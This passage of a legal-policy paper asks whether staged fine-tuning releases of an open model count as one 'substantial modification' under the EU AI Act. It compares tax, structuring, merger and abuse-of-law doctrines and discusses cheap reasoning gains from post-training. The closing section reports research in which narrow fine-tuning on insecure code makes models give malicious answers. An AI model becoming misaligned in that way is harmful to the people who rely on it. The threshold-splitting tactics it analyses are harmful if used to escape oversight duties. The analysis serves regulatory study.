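The binding commitment test, from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), is the strictest. The telephone company Pacific had moved part of its business into a new company and offered its shareholders the new company's shares at a discount. They would owe no tax on the discount if "the distribution" covered at least 80% of the new company. Pacific offered 57% in 1961 and the other 43% in 1963. It had told shareholders in 1961 that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, but the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1961 offer could count as the first step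 of a larger distribution only if Pacific had been bound to take the later step.

A year later, the United States Court of Claims applied the looser end result test in *King Enter. Inc. v. U.S* (1969). The juice company Minute Maid had bought a coffee producer, Tenco, in 1959, paying partly in its own shares, and merged Tenco into itself the next spring. One of Tenco's former shareholders argued that the purchase and merger were a single reorganisation, which would make the Minute Maid shares it received tax-free. The government replied that Minute Maid had never been bound to carry out the merger. The court sided with the shareholder because Minute Maid had intended the merger from the outset. The court reasoned that if only binding commitments counted, taxpayers could escape the doctrine by not making any.

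Under the third test, mutual interdependence, courts ask whether one step would have been "fruitless" without the others. The Seventh Circuit's *Redding v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1980) concerned a water company that gave its shareholders warrants to buy shares in a property subsidiary. Two warrants and $5 bought one share. The shareholders wanted the court to treat the warrants and the shares as one distribution, because the tax exemption covered only shares. The court refused, partly because the warrants had value of their own and traded for between 39 cents and $1.05 during the two weeks they lasted. The water company would also have raised its money if nobody had used a warrant, because underwriters had agreed to buy any unsold shares. The court also considered the other two tests, and treated the lack of a binding commitment as only one factor.

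In all three cases, the taxpayers wanted the steps joined. *Gordon* and *Redding* both involved a narrow exemption with detailed conditions, so courts might be more willing to join steps when someone is trying to avoid a duty. According to The Tax Adviser, courts seldom use the binding commitment test.

### The British approach

British judges start from the statute rather than a separate list of tests. In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*, decided by the House of Lords in 1981, a farming company had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. The scheme produced two assets, one of which lost value while the other gained it, and left the company where it had started, apart from fees and expenses. Lord Wilberforce held that courts didn't have to consider each step separately if the parties intended to carry out the series as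 a whole. This applied even if no contract required the parties to complete the series, as long as there was no practical likelihood that they would stop halfway.

Three years later, in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), the House of Lords extended this to a scheme with lasting effects. The Dawsons wanted to sell a company, but first exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then made the sale. The judges taxed them as if they had sold directly to the buyer. Lord Brightman said that courts should disregard steps inserted into such a scheme with no business purpose except avoiding tax.

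The House of Lords gave the approach its modern form in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004). A court first uses the provision's purpose to work out what kind of transaction it covers, then decides whether the actual transaction, viewed realistically, is of that kind. A finance company had bought a gas pipeline for about £91 million, leased it back to the seller and claimed a tax allowance for the expenditure. As Miller (2004) reported in *Please, Re-Lease Me …!*, the company won, although lower tribunals had found that the steps formed a preordained scheme. The allowance depended on the buyer spending money on the pipeline and owning it, and the company had done both. Proving that steps were planned together is therefore not enough unless the provision is also concerned with their combined effect.

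British judges have disagreed about how certain the later steps must be. In *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen)* (1989), the owners of a company moved their shares to an Isle of Man company while negotiating a sale that might have fallen through. The majority refused to treat the transfer and the sale as one transaction. Lord Oliver said that planning the sale wasn't enough, and that the parties had to have agreed its main terms. The UK Supreme Court set a lower standard in *Rossendale* (2021), a case about property taxes. The Court of Appeal's *Altrad Services Ltd v HMRC* (2024) quotes its reasoning that later steps needn't have been certain to happen, as long as somebody planned them when the first step took place and they did happen.

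### A training programme released as five versions

Neither country's case law governs the EU's AI Act, but an invented example shows how the courts' tests would apply to models. Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its board approves a budget for another 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which would cost about $4.2 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The company does this training in five steps of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, each continuing from the last, and releases the five resulting versions three months apart.

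Each version adds 20% of the base model's compute, so none meets the one-third criterion. Together they add 100%, and the fourth version takes the total past 10^25 FLOP.

The binding commitment test would treat the versions as separate. A board can cancel a budget it has approved, and a published roadmap is much like Pacific's announcement that it expected to sell the rest of its shares. The versions would count as a single transaction if the company had signed a contract to deliver all five to a customer.

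The end result test would treat the steps as one transaction, because the company intended from the start to complete the whole programme. The interdependence test probably wouldn't, because customers could use the first version even if the company never trained another, much as the water company's shareholders could sell their warrants.

A British court following *Rossendale* could consider the programme as a whole, since the company planned and released all five versions. It would then have to decide whether the rule applies to programmes or to individual releases. I think the rule is better read as covering the programme, because the one-third criterion is meant to catch noticeable changes to a model, and this programme changes the model by the same amount however many releases it is split into. The company could reply that its releases served real customers, unlike the empty steps in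 *Furniss*. But the Supreme Court said in *Rossendale* that judges should look at the facts as a whole even when the individual steps have a commercial purpose.

Now suppose the board approves only the first version. After each release, it uses the test results and sales to decide whether to pay for another version and what data to use, and it approves four more. The compute is the same as before, and the final weights could be identical, but none of the tests for a single transaction would combine the versions.

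The US Tax Court dealt with a similar sequence in a case summarised in MSSU's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*. A conservation group had options to buy three parcels of land, but it depended on Congress for the money. The court found that the group wasn't obliged to buy all three and didn't treat the purchases as a single transaction. British judges would probably not combine the changes to the model either. The company may always have hoped to keep improving it, but Lord Oliver said in *Craven* that having a certain kind of later transaction in mind wasn't enough to join the steps.

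| Test | Whole programme planned at the start | Each version decided after the last |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Separate, unless a contract requires the later versions | Separate |
| End result | Joined | Separate |
| Mutual interdependence | Probably separate | Separate |
| British approach after *Rossendale* | Probably joined | Probably separate |

A regulator would only have to show that the company planned two of the five versions together, because any two add 40% of the base model's compute. If each version added only 10%, the regulator would have to show that the company planned four together.

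Many companies would fall between the two cases, with a budget for the whole programme and a decision to make after each version. A company might even add decision points to its plan so that the versions would be treated as separate. The House of Lords faced a similar tactic in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* (2004), where the parties had deliberately built in a small risk that their scheme would fail. The judges still treated the scheme as a whole, because the risk was commercially irrelevant. TaxationWeb contrasts this with *Craven*, where the uncertainty came from outside the scheme.

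The same distinction would work for models. If a company continued training only when a version passed a test it was almost certain to pass, the versions would still count as a single transaction. They might not if nobody knew whether the next version would be good enough to sell.

### Why training looks like a series of separate steps

Real uncertainty is normal in model development. A developer trains a version, tests it, finds weaknesses and changes the data or the method. Extra training on code might make the model worse at something else, so the developer might go back to an earlier version. Before the first version exists, a developer can plan how much compute to use for the fifth, but it can't know in much detail what the fifth will need.

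Most versions also depend on earlier versions but not on later ones. The third version can't exist without the second, because it starts from the second's weights, but the second works without the third. The Seventh Circuit made the same point about warrants. Nobody could use a warrant before the company issued it, but issuing it didn't require anyone to use it. The interdependence test would join every chain, including those made by unrelated developers, if dependence on earlier steps were enough, but it will join very few if earlier steps must also depend on later ones.

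A stage that is not very useful by itself would be an exception. In Cursor's experiments, part of the benefit of continued pre-training appeared only after reinforcement learning. A company that released a model between those two stages might struggle to argue that the unfinished model was a separate product.

The Tax Court's comparison to a detour from A to D also doesn't fit training well. Someone selling a company can get the same price without using the Isle of Man company, but a developer can't skip the intermediate weights, because training changes a model gradually. The developer can only choose whether to stop and release them. If it released a version that nobody used and replaced it a few days later, a regulator could fairly ask what the release was for. That is close to asking whether the developer split the work to avoid a duty, which calls for a different kind of rule.

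### What planning documents can show

The end result test depends on what the company intended, and companies often leave evidence of their intentions. In *Altrad*, an industrial services company sold equipment to a bank in December 2010, leased it back for three weeks and then bought it back, hoping to claim tax allowances on it again. Almost six months earlier, the accounting firm KPMG had sent the company's group a paper describing the steps, in which it estimated a tax saving of about £6.4 million on equipment worth £23 million. A tribunal found that the company had followed the steps described in the paper, and the Court of Appeal treated them as parts of one scheme.

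The United States Court of Claims had much less evidence in *King*, because no document from before the purchase mentioned merging Tenco. It relied on what it called "tell-tale facts". Minute Maid's general counsel had already discussed merging its subsidiaries with the company's president. The merger would save about $50,000 in duplicated costs and bring large tax benefits. The court didn't believe that experienced businesspeople had spent millions of dollars without thinking about any of this.

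A training programme can leave similar traces. About 1,200 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take 15 months to complete the invented programme. The first version would take only three of those months. If the company had already reserved the chips for all 15 months when it started, it was probably planning more than one version. A contract for five times as much data as the first version needed would also suggest this, as would a roadmap shown to investors.

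The training settings can also be evidence. Developers often shrink the adjustments to a model's weights over the course of a run, on a schedule based on the run's planned length. If the first version's schedule was set for the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would have trouble claiming it had planned only a fifth of that.

Each of these records could have an innocent explanation. A company can use reserved chips to train a different model or serve customers, and it can reuse data. Roadmaps often list products that are never released. A regulator would have a stronger case if several records referred to the same model and the later versions roughly matched them.

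Documents will also be less useful as evidence of a plan when the steps are small. At Heim and Koessler's prices, each version in the example costs about $840,000, and a company could rent the chips for one version at a time. If it knew that long-term plans could trigger duties, it might avoid writing them down. The rule would then be hardest on companies that plan carefully and keep good records, habits a safety regulator should want to encourage. Large companies would find it harder to avoid leaving evidence, because they often have to arrange chips, data and funding well in advance.

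### The cost in predictability

Judges have long recognised that treating separate steps as one transaction makes the law harder to predict. In *Gordon*, the US Supreme Court objected that the tax due on a 1961 transaction could remain unsettled indefinitely, depending on what the company, Pacific, did next. The Seventh Circuit called the three American tests for joining steps "notably abstruse", even for tax law. In *Furniss*, Lord Scarman said the courts would have to work out the limits of acceptable tax avoidance case by case, because legislation was too blunt to set them. Vella's book chapter on *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* is subtitled "Living with uncertainty".

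*Altrad* shows how long the uncertainty can last. The first tribunal ruled for the tax authority in 2020, the Upper Tribunal ruled for the taxpayers in 2022, and the Court of Appeal ruled for the tax authority in 2024. By then, nobody was challenging the first tribunal's findings of fact, and the transactions were more than 13 years old. Sir Launcelot Henderson, who wrote the 2024 judgment, had also written the Court of Appeal's ruling on this point in *Rossendale*, which the Supreme Court overturned. The legal basis and scope of *Rossendale* were still the central issue in a 2025 Court of Appeal case, *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*.

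Delays like this would do more harm in AI regulation than in tax. A tax authority can still collect the money if it wins after 13 years, but even a two-year delay would leave a regulator unable to have a model tested before its release.

The Supreme Court's objection in *Gordon* is easier to answer. A regulator could leave the first version's status unchanged and apply the duties only from the version that takes the planned total past a third, which in the example is the second. The company would know the compute figures by then, but it would not know whether the regulator would accept that it had planned the two versions separately.

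Some vagueness may be useful, because a company that doesn't know exactly where the limit is has a reason to stay well below it. But a start-up that releases one version at a time for ordinary engineering reasons would face the same uncertainty. A rule that added up the compute across versions would be easier for the start-up to follow, and would also cover a company that decided on each version separately.

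Until such a rule exists, the European Commission could reduce the uncertainty by answering questions in advance. Minute Maid asked the American tax authorities on 5 January 1960 how they would treat one aspect of the Tenco merger, and had an answer by 25 February. A company planning several versions could describe its programme to the AI Office and ask whether the versions would count as one modification. The answer would hold only while the company kept to that plan, so a developer that changed its plan after every test might have to ask again each time.

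## Tests of purpose and bans on splitting

A company that plans several versions of a model can tell a regulator how much compute each will use, but it can't easily prove why it wants to release them separately. That reason matters under laws with a purpose test, which applies only if somebody split a transaction to escape a duty. Such a test can catch tactics that nobody foresaw when drafting the threshold. But the authorities have to prove a motive, a difficulty the United States has faced for four decades in its law on cash transactions.

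### The crime of structuring

American banks add up only one day's cash when they apply the $10,000 reporting threshold, so a customer with $19,000 can deposit half on Monday and half on Tuesday without triggering a report. The bank, which has the duty to report, has done nothing wrong. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, several appeals courts didn't consider the customer's conduct a crime either, which hampered cases against people laundering drug money.

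Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement, even if the money is lawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

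The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him that it had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. He admitted that he had done this to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him.

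The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalties then applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring was illegal. The majority noted that people can have innocent reasons for splitting cash, such as fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse. It also cited an example the Court had given in 1873, when a two-cent stamp duty applied to cheques of $20 or more. Someone who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the duty by writing two cheques for $10. The dissenting judges replied that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates such payments.

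Investigators had seldom collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was a crime, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Within the year, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which took effect on 23 September 1994 and omitted the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the customer knew about the bank's duty and split the cash to evade it, but not that the customer knew splitting it was illegal.

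A ban on splitting model changes would raise the same drafting question. A start-up might know about the one-third criterion and deliberately stay under it, believing that this was lawful. If the ban applied only to developers who knew they were breaking the law, the start-up could avoid liability by not asking a lawyer. If it applied to anyone who intended to stay under the threshold, it could punish developers for the kind of planning that most thresholds allow.

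### Seizures of lawfully earned money

The government can also seize structured money through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a criminal charge against the owner. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used this power. TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets by civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring, in fiscal years 2012 to 2014.

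TIGTA dropped five cases that didn't fit its criteria and couldn't classify another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for any crime besides structuring. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

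Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA read the warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases, and 209 of them listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also included transactions above $10,000, which suggests that the owners weren't always trying to avoid a report. The documents for only six cases included evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure.

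In 54 of the 229 interviews TIGTA reviewed, owners gave good explanations, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could hold. TIGTA could confirm in only 11 of these cases that investigators had considered or checked the explanation.

In 141 of the 229 interviews (62%), the owner knew that large transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below $10,000, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten owners were innocent of structuring. The IRS correctly objected that structuring is illegal wherever the money comes from. TIGTA's criticism was that the forfeiture programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises but had mostly taken money from people with no other known offence. A purpose test can therefore identify deliberate avoidance and still catch people whom lawmakers were not very worried about.

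The IRS stopped most seizures of lawfully earned money in October 2014, and Congress put similar limits into law in 2019. Structuring lawful money is still a crime, but under section 1201 of the *Taxpayer First Act*, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to hide another crime. The agency must try to notify the owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks for a court hearing normally gets one within another 30 days. President Trump signed the law on 1 July. It bears the names of business owners affected by such seizures, including two clients of the Institute for Justice, the campaign group that published *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019).

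### A merger rule that ignores the split

American merger officials can disregard the splitting of a deal instead of punishing it. Rule 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), covers any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to report a merger. Officials apply the law to the substance of the deal, and a company that should have reported it faces the ordinary penalty for failing to do so.

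For example, in 1991 the consumer-goods company Sara Lee, which already had about 90% of the shoe polish sold through American mass marketers, bought the shoe-care business of a competitor, Reckitt & Colman. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* (1996), Sara Lee's negotiators feared a challenge from the competition authorities. They offered to buy only the whole business, but always on condition that the price of the American assets stayed below $15 million, the threshold for notifying the authorities. The parties then signed two contracts, one for the American assets at $13.1 million and one for the British assets at $12.7 million. In their own cash-flow projections, the negotiators had valued the American assets at about $17.2 million and the British assets at $10.6 million.

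Sara Lee agreed to pay $3.1 million, a record for this kind of violation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sara Lee Will Pay Record $3.1 Million Civil Penalty* (1996). The maximum penalty was $10,000 a day, or about $12 million for the period in the complaint. Evidence of motive strengthened the government's case, but rule 801.90 was only its alternative argument. Its main argument, which it could support with the company's own valuations, was that the American assets were worth more than $15 million, so Sara Lee had to report the purchase whatever its motive.

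In 2019 the FTC explained its test of purpose after a case against Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba needed money and wanted to sell a medical subsidiary before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. It sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share and options for about $6 billion. Canon exercised the options after the review. The FTC accepted that Toshiba's wish for quick cash may have been legitimate, but said that a legitimate reason for the overall deal doesn't rule out a purpose of avoiding notification. The test was whether the benefit of the deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying the merger notification. In this case it did, and each company paid $2.5 million. A tax saving unrelated to the notification would not have counted against them.

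The FTC also said that a motive to avoid review isn't enough to make a purchase a violation. An investor who buys shares worth slightly less than the threshold to avoid a review doesn't break the rule, because the purchase is also below the threshold in substance. Applied to models, this would protect a company that planned to add 40% of the base model's compute but added only 30% after reading the guidelines. A company that added 20% five times would lose that protection only if the law treated the five steps as one modification in substance. Rule 801.90 works because merger law already has rules for which purchases to add together. The EU's AI Act has no such rules for downstream modifiers.

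HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) calls enforcement of the rule "sporadic". All the completed cases the law firm describes ended in settlements, so they show little about how a court would interpret the rule. The firm also discusses a December 2025 deal in which the chip maker Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of a smaller company, Groq, and hired many of its key staff. American law requires no notification for either step, but two senators suggested that Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. HSF Kramer replies that nobody acted as a hidden agent, that the steps combined would not amount to a notifiable purchase, and that Groq is still in business.

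Companies can't easily find out in advance whether a plan would count as avoidance. In 2011 an FTC official told a lawyer that the staff no longer advised on whether a structure was an avoidance device, because they had "no way of knowing the intent of the parties". The AI Office would have the same problem with any rule that depended on purpose if it answered questions about planned releases.

### Two European clauses

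The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13(1) forbids companies to divide their services by any means in order to get round these thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. For example, a company with 60 million users couldn't avoid these duties by moving half of them to a nearly identical app.

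Directive 2014/24 on public procurement relies less on motive. Public authorities must follow EU tendering rules when a contract's estimated value reaches a threshold. Under Article 5(3), an authority may not choose a valuation method with the intention of escaping those rules. It also may not subdivide a purchase with the effect of escaping them, unless objective reasons justify the division. For example, the directive's preamble allows an authority to value a school's purchases separately from those of other schools if the school is independently responsible for them.

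| Provision | What the authorities must establish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US structuring offence | The customer knew of the bank's duty and split the cash to evade it | Criminal penalties, and sometimes loss of the money |
| US merger rule 801.90 | The purpose was to avoid notification, and the deal was in substance notifiable | The notification duty applies to the real deal |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13(1) | The company divided its services to get round the thresholds | The Commission can still designate it |
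| Procurement directive, Article 5(3), on subdivision | Dividing the purchase took it outside the rules, without an objective reason | The tendering rules apply to the whole purchase |

The procurement wording suits AI models better than the other three, because a regulator can calculate the effect of a split without investigating the developer's intent. The developer, which knows why it released several versions, would have to give the reason. The exception is the weak point, because a developer can almost always give a sincere engineering reason for training in stages. If that were enough, the clause would catch very little.

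EU judges have been strict about such reasons. In 2012, under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice ruled against Germany over a municipality that had renovated a public hall in stages and hired architects under separate contracts. The municipality had budgetary reasons for working in stages, but the Court counted the contracts together because the work had a single economic and technical function. A regulator could likewise accept that a developer had good reasons to release five versions and still count their compute as one modification.

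### Abuse of law without a written clause

The AI Act contains no clause against splitting training, but a general principle of EU law prohibits abuse of its rules. The Court of Justice set out the modern test for abuse in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). A German company had collected EU export subsidies on potato products that it sent to Switzerland, and the goods then travelled straight back unaltered. The objective part of the test is that the company met the formal conditions of a rule without achieving the rule's purpose, and the subjective part is that it intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially.

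In *Halifax* (2006), the Court applied the principle to value added tax. A bank that could recover less than 5% of the tax on its building costs arranged the construction of call centres through its subsidiaries to recover all of it. The Court held that an arrangement is abusive if it gives a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and if objective factors show that this advantage was its essential aim. The authorities can then apply the tax as if the abusive transactions had not happened. But the principle does not apply if the activity may have some explanation besides the tax advantage.

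In *Cussens* (2017), the Court held that the authorities could apply the principle directly, even though Ireland had no legislation giving effect to it. The owners of 15 Irish holiday homes had granted a connected company leases of just over 20 years, then cancelled them about a month later so that sales to the eventual buyers would be free of the tax.

The Commission could argue from these cases that it needs no new clause for models either. If a company released five versions only to stay within the one-third criterion, it would follow the wording of the guidelines but defeat their aim, which is to make someone responsible for a significantly changed model. The company would gain by avoiding a provider's duties, much as the Irish owners gained by avoiding a tax. The Commission could then treat the five versions as one modification.

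The company could argue that its versions were working products with customers, unlike leases that lasted a month or goods that crossed the border and came straight back. Under *Halifax*, a claim of abuse fails if there is another plausible explanation for the conduct. The company could also say that it relied on a criterion that the Commission wrote and repeated in its FAQ. Finally, EU legislators expressly banned splitting in the Digital Markets Act but included no such ban in the AI Act two years later. A general principle applies even without an express ban, but the contrast would help the company argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

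The company's case looks stronger for ordinary commercial releases. The Commission might succeed against a sham, such as a version that nobody could obtain and the company replaced within days. Even then, it would have trouble imposing a fine for the period before its decision, because the Court said in *Emsland-Stärke* and *Halifax* that a penalty requires a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Commission could more easily require the company to carry out a provider's duties from then on. An express clause would make both the duty and the fine easier to defend.

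### Planning, "avoision" and breach

Some lawyers call conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the idea to the AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They include only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. They sort this conduct by whether the company is trying to stay outside the Act's scope, fit one of its exemptions, or qualify for a category with lighter duties.

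Splitting a modification is one way to try to reach a lighter regulatory category. Among such attempts, Yew and colleagues list several kinds of "FLOP-gaming", such as distilling a small model from one above the systemic-risk threshold, or spreading training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total compute. They also expect companies that use high-risk AI systems to limit their technical changes to avoid making a "substantial modification". As a historical parallel, they describe a 2001 Chrysler car. The company imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under less demanding environmental rules.

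Their criteria help separate three situations under the current EU rules. A company that adds 30% of the base model's compute and stops is planning lawfully. The Commission set the threshold at a third because it expects smaller changes to matter less, so staying below it doesn't go against the rule's intent. A company that adds 20% five times to avoid becoming a provider is in the grey area, since each step fits the wording but together they add as much training as the base model received. A company that adds 50% in one run and tells the Commission it was 30% is in breach, because giving the Commission false information can bring a fine whatever the model's status.

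The Act's intent is hard to determine. Yew and colleagues say it aims both to promote innovation and to prevent harm. A small company could defend its modest releases as the innovation the Act is meant to encourage, and a regulator could object that the untested result is the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that courts had yet to interpret the Act, and that some of the conduct they describe might not work.

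### Looking for a purpose in a release history

Suppose two companies each release four versions of an open model, three months apart, and each version adds 20% of the base model's compute. One company releases a version whenever its tests show an improvement. The other follows a lawyer's plan to stay within the one-third criterion. Their public records would be identical, so a regulator would need internal documents to tell them apart.

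Larger steps would look more suspicious, as deposits of $9,500 do, but a suspicious pattern is weak evidence of evasion if evasion is rare. For example, 1,000 companies might make successive changes that add up to more than a third of the base model's compute, with 50 of them splitting deliberately. If a regulator investigated every company whose steps all fell between 25% and 33%, and that pattern fit 80% of the evaders and 10% of the others, it would investigate 40 evaders and 95 honest companies. About 70% of its suspects would be innocent. Evaders could also avoid investigation by using steps of 20%.

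Motives are also often mixed. A company may release an early version partly to earn revenue and partly because the duties would delay a larger one. The revenue might be enough to defeat a claim of abuse under *Halifax*, but the same release could fail the FTC's test, which would depend on where the benefit came from. Revenue earned because customers wanted an early version would be harmless, but revenue earned only by skipping a required assessment would resemble Toshiba's quick cash.

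A purpose test doesn't cover unconnected developers who build on each other's models, because none of them has split anything, however much training they add in total. This is true even if the last developer knows the total and is glad that no duties apply, since that developer didn't create the gap. The procurement wording wouldn't cover them either unless lawmakers first decided that changes by different people could form a single modification.

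A ban on evasion must identify the duty being evaded, which is a further difficulty under the EU's guidelines. Section 5324 names the reporting requirements it protects from evasion, and the merger rules contain fixed thresholds, but the EU's one-third criterion only indicates that a change is significant. If a company stays at 32% and the Commission decides that its change was significant anyway, the company was a provider all along and has breached its duties, whatever its motive. If the change wasn't significant, the company had no duties to evade. A ban on evading the criterion would therefore punish a company for staying below a figure that doesn't determine its legal duties.

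A purpose test would be of little use until the Commission had a definite rule for adding up modifications. The test could then cover attempts to evade that rule, for example by recording one training run as two or using a front company for the last step. Such evasion usually leaves evidence besides the release dates, such as altered records or a company with no staff of its own, so a regulator could act without guessing why a developer released its models when it did.

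## How little compute a large change can take

Since 2025, researchers have made large changes to models with far less than a third of the base model's training compute, in some cases less than a ten-thousandth. A developer who can get what it wants from one such run can avoid the regulatory duties without splitting the change. Rules that add up modifications, and bans on evading those rules, don't cover this case because they are based on the assumption that a large change takes a lot of training compute.

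### Cheap gains in reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. One of Google's Gemini models had generated a solution to each question, including the intermediate reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs a few tens of dollars according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The team tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It solved 15 (50%), up from 8 (26.7%) before fine-tuning.

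The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the training program went through them five times. By the standard estimate, this took:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

Muennighoff and colleagues say that pre-training covers "trillions of tokens". Even if the base model had been trained on only one trillion, the fine-tuning would have used about 0.0024% as much compute as the pre-training, or about 1/14,000 of the amount set by the one-third criterion.

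The choice of data mattered more than the amount of compute. With 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, the model scored 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples in the pool took 394 chip-hours instead of seven, and the model solved only one more problem than with the selected 1,000. A week after the first release, the team used DeepSeek's R1 model to regenerate the solutions to the same questions, then repeated the training. The new version scored 50% on the 2025 exam, up from 26.7%.

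Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied it to the base version of its DeepSeek-V3 model, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Training the resulting model, R1-Zero, took 101,000 H800 chip-hours and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and built R1, whose output is easier to read. This took another 46,000 chip-hours, including data generation.

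DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip, according to its developers' report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). R1-Zero therefore took 3.6% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, and the two reasoning models together took 5.3%. These figures imply that DeepSeek's later training made up about 5% of R1's total compute, compared with about 20% in the study for the Joint Research Centre. The share in FLOP is probably lower still, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text than in pre-training.

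Newer methods need less compute. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, one token at a time. The most likely token differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained version's top token was nearly always among the original's five most likely. When the researchers swapped in just those tokens while the original model was writing its answer, it scored as well as the trained version, but random swaps didn't help.

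Akgül and colleagues then designed a method that trains a model only at the points where it is most uncertain. After training on tens of problems for a few minutes on one chip, models matched or beat those trained with full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. The tests used problems with checkable answers and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for long tasks such as running a software project.

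Training models to do longer tasks has also become cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training an agent that researches questions and writes up the answers for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent of similar quality. Most of the saving came from scoring the agent's attempts in more detail, which cut the number of training steps from 1,900 to 140. As such methods improve, developers can make larger changes with a third of the base model's compute.

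Akgül and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly selects solutions the original model could already produce, rather than adding new abilities. Even so, a model that usually solves a problem on the first attempt is much more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one that solves it occasionally. Their argument matters more for deciding who could have foreseen the change. If the original model already had the ability, its provider might have found it by giving the model many attempts at each problem.

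### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that weren't in the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

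Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They confirmed it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models once through 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The only two models that became misaligned in both of their training runs had more than 200 billion parameters. When trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. The researchers note that this is partly because medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern safety and harm.

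These training runs were even smaller than the one for s1. At a generous estimate of 1,000 tokens each, the 5,400 code examples would total 5.4 million tokens. For a base model trained on at least a trillion tokens, that is at most about 0.0005% of the original compute.

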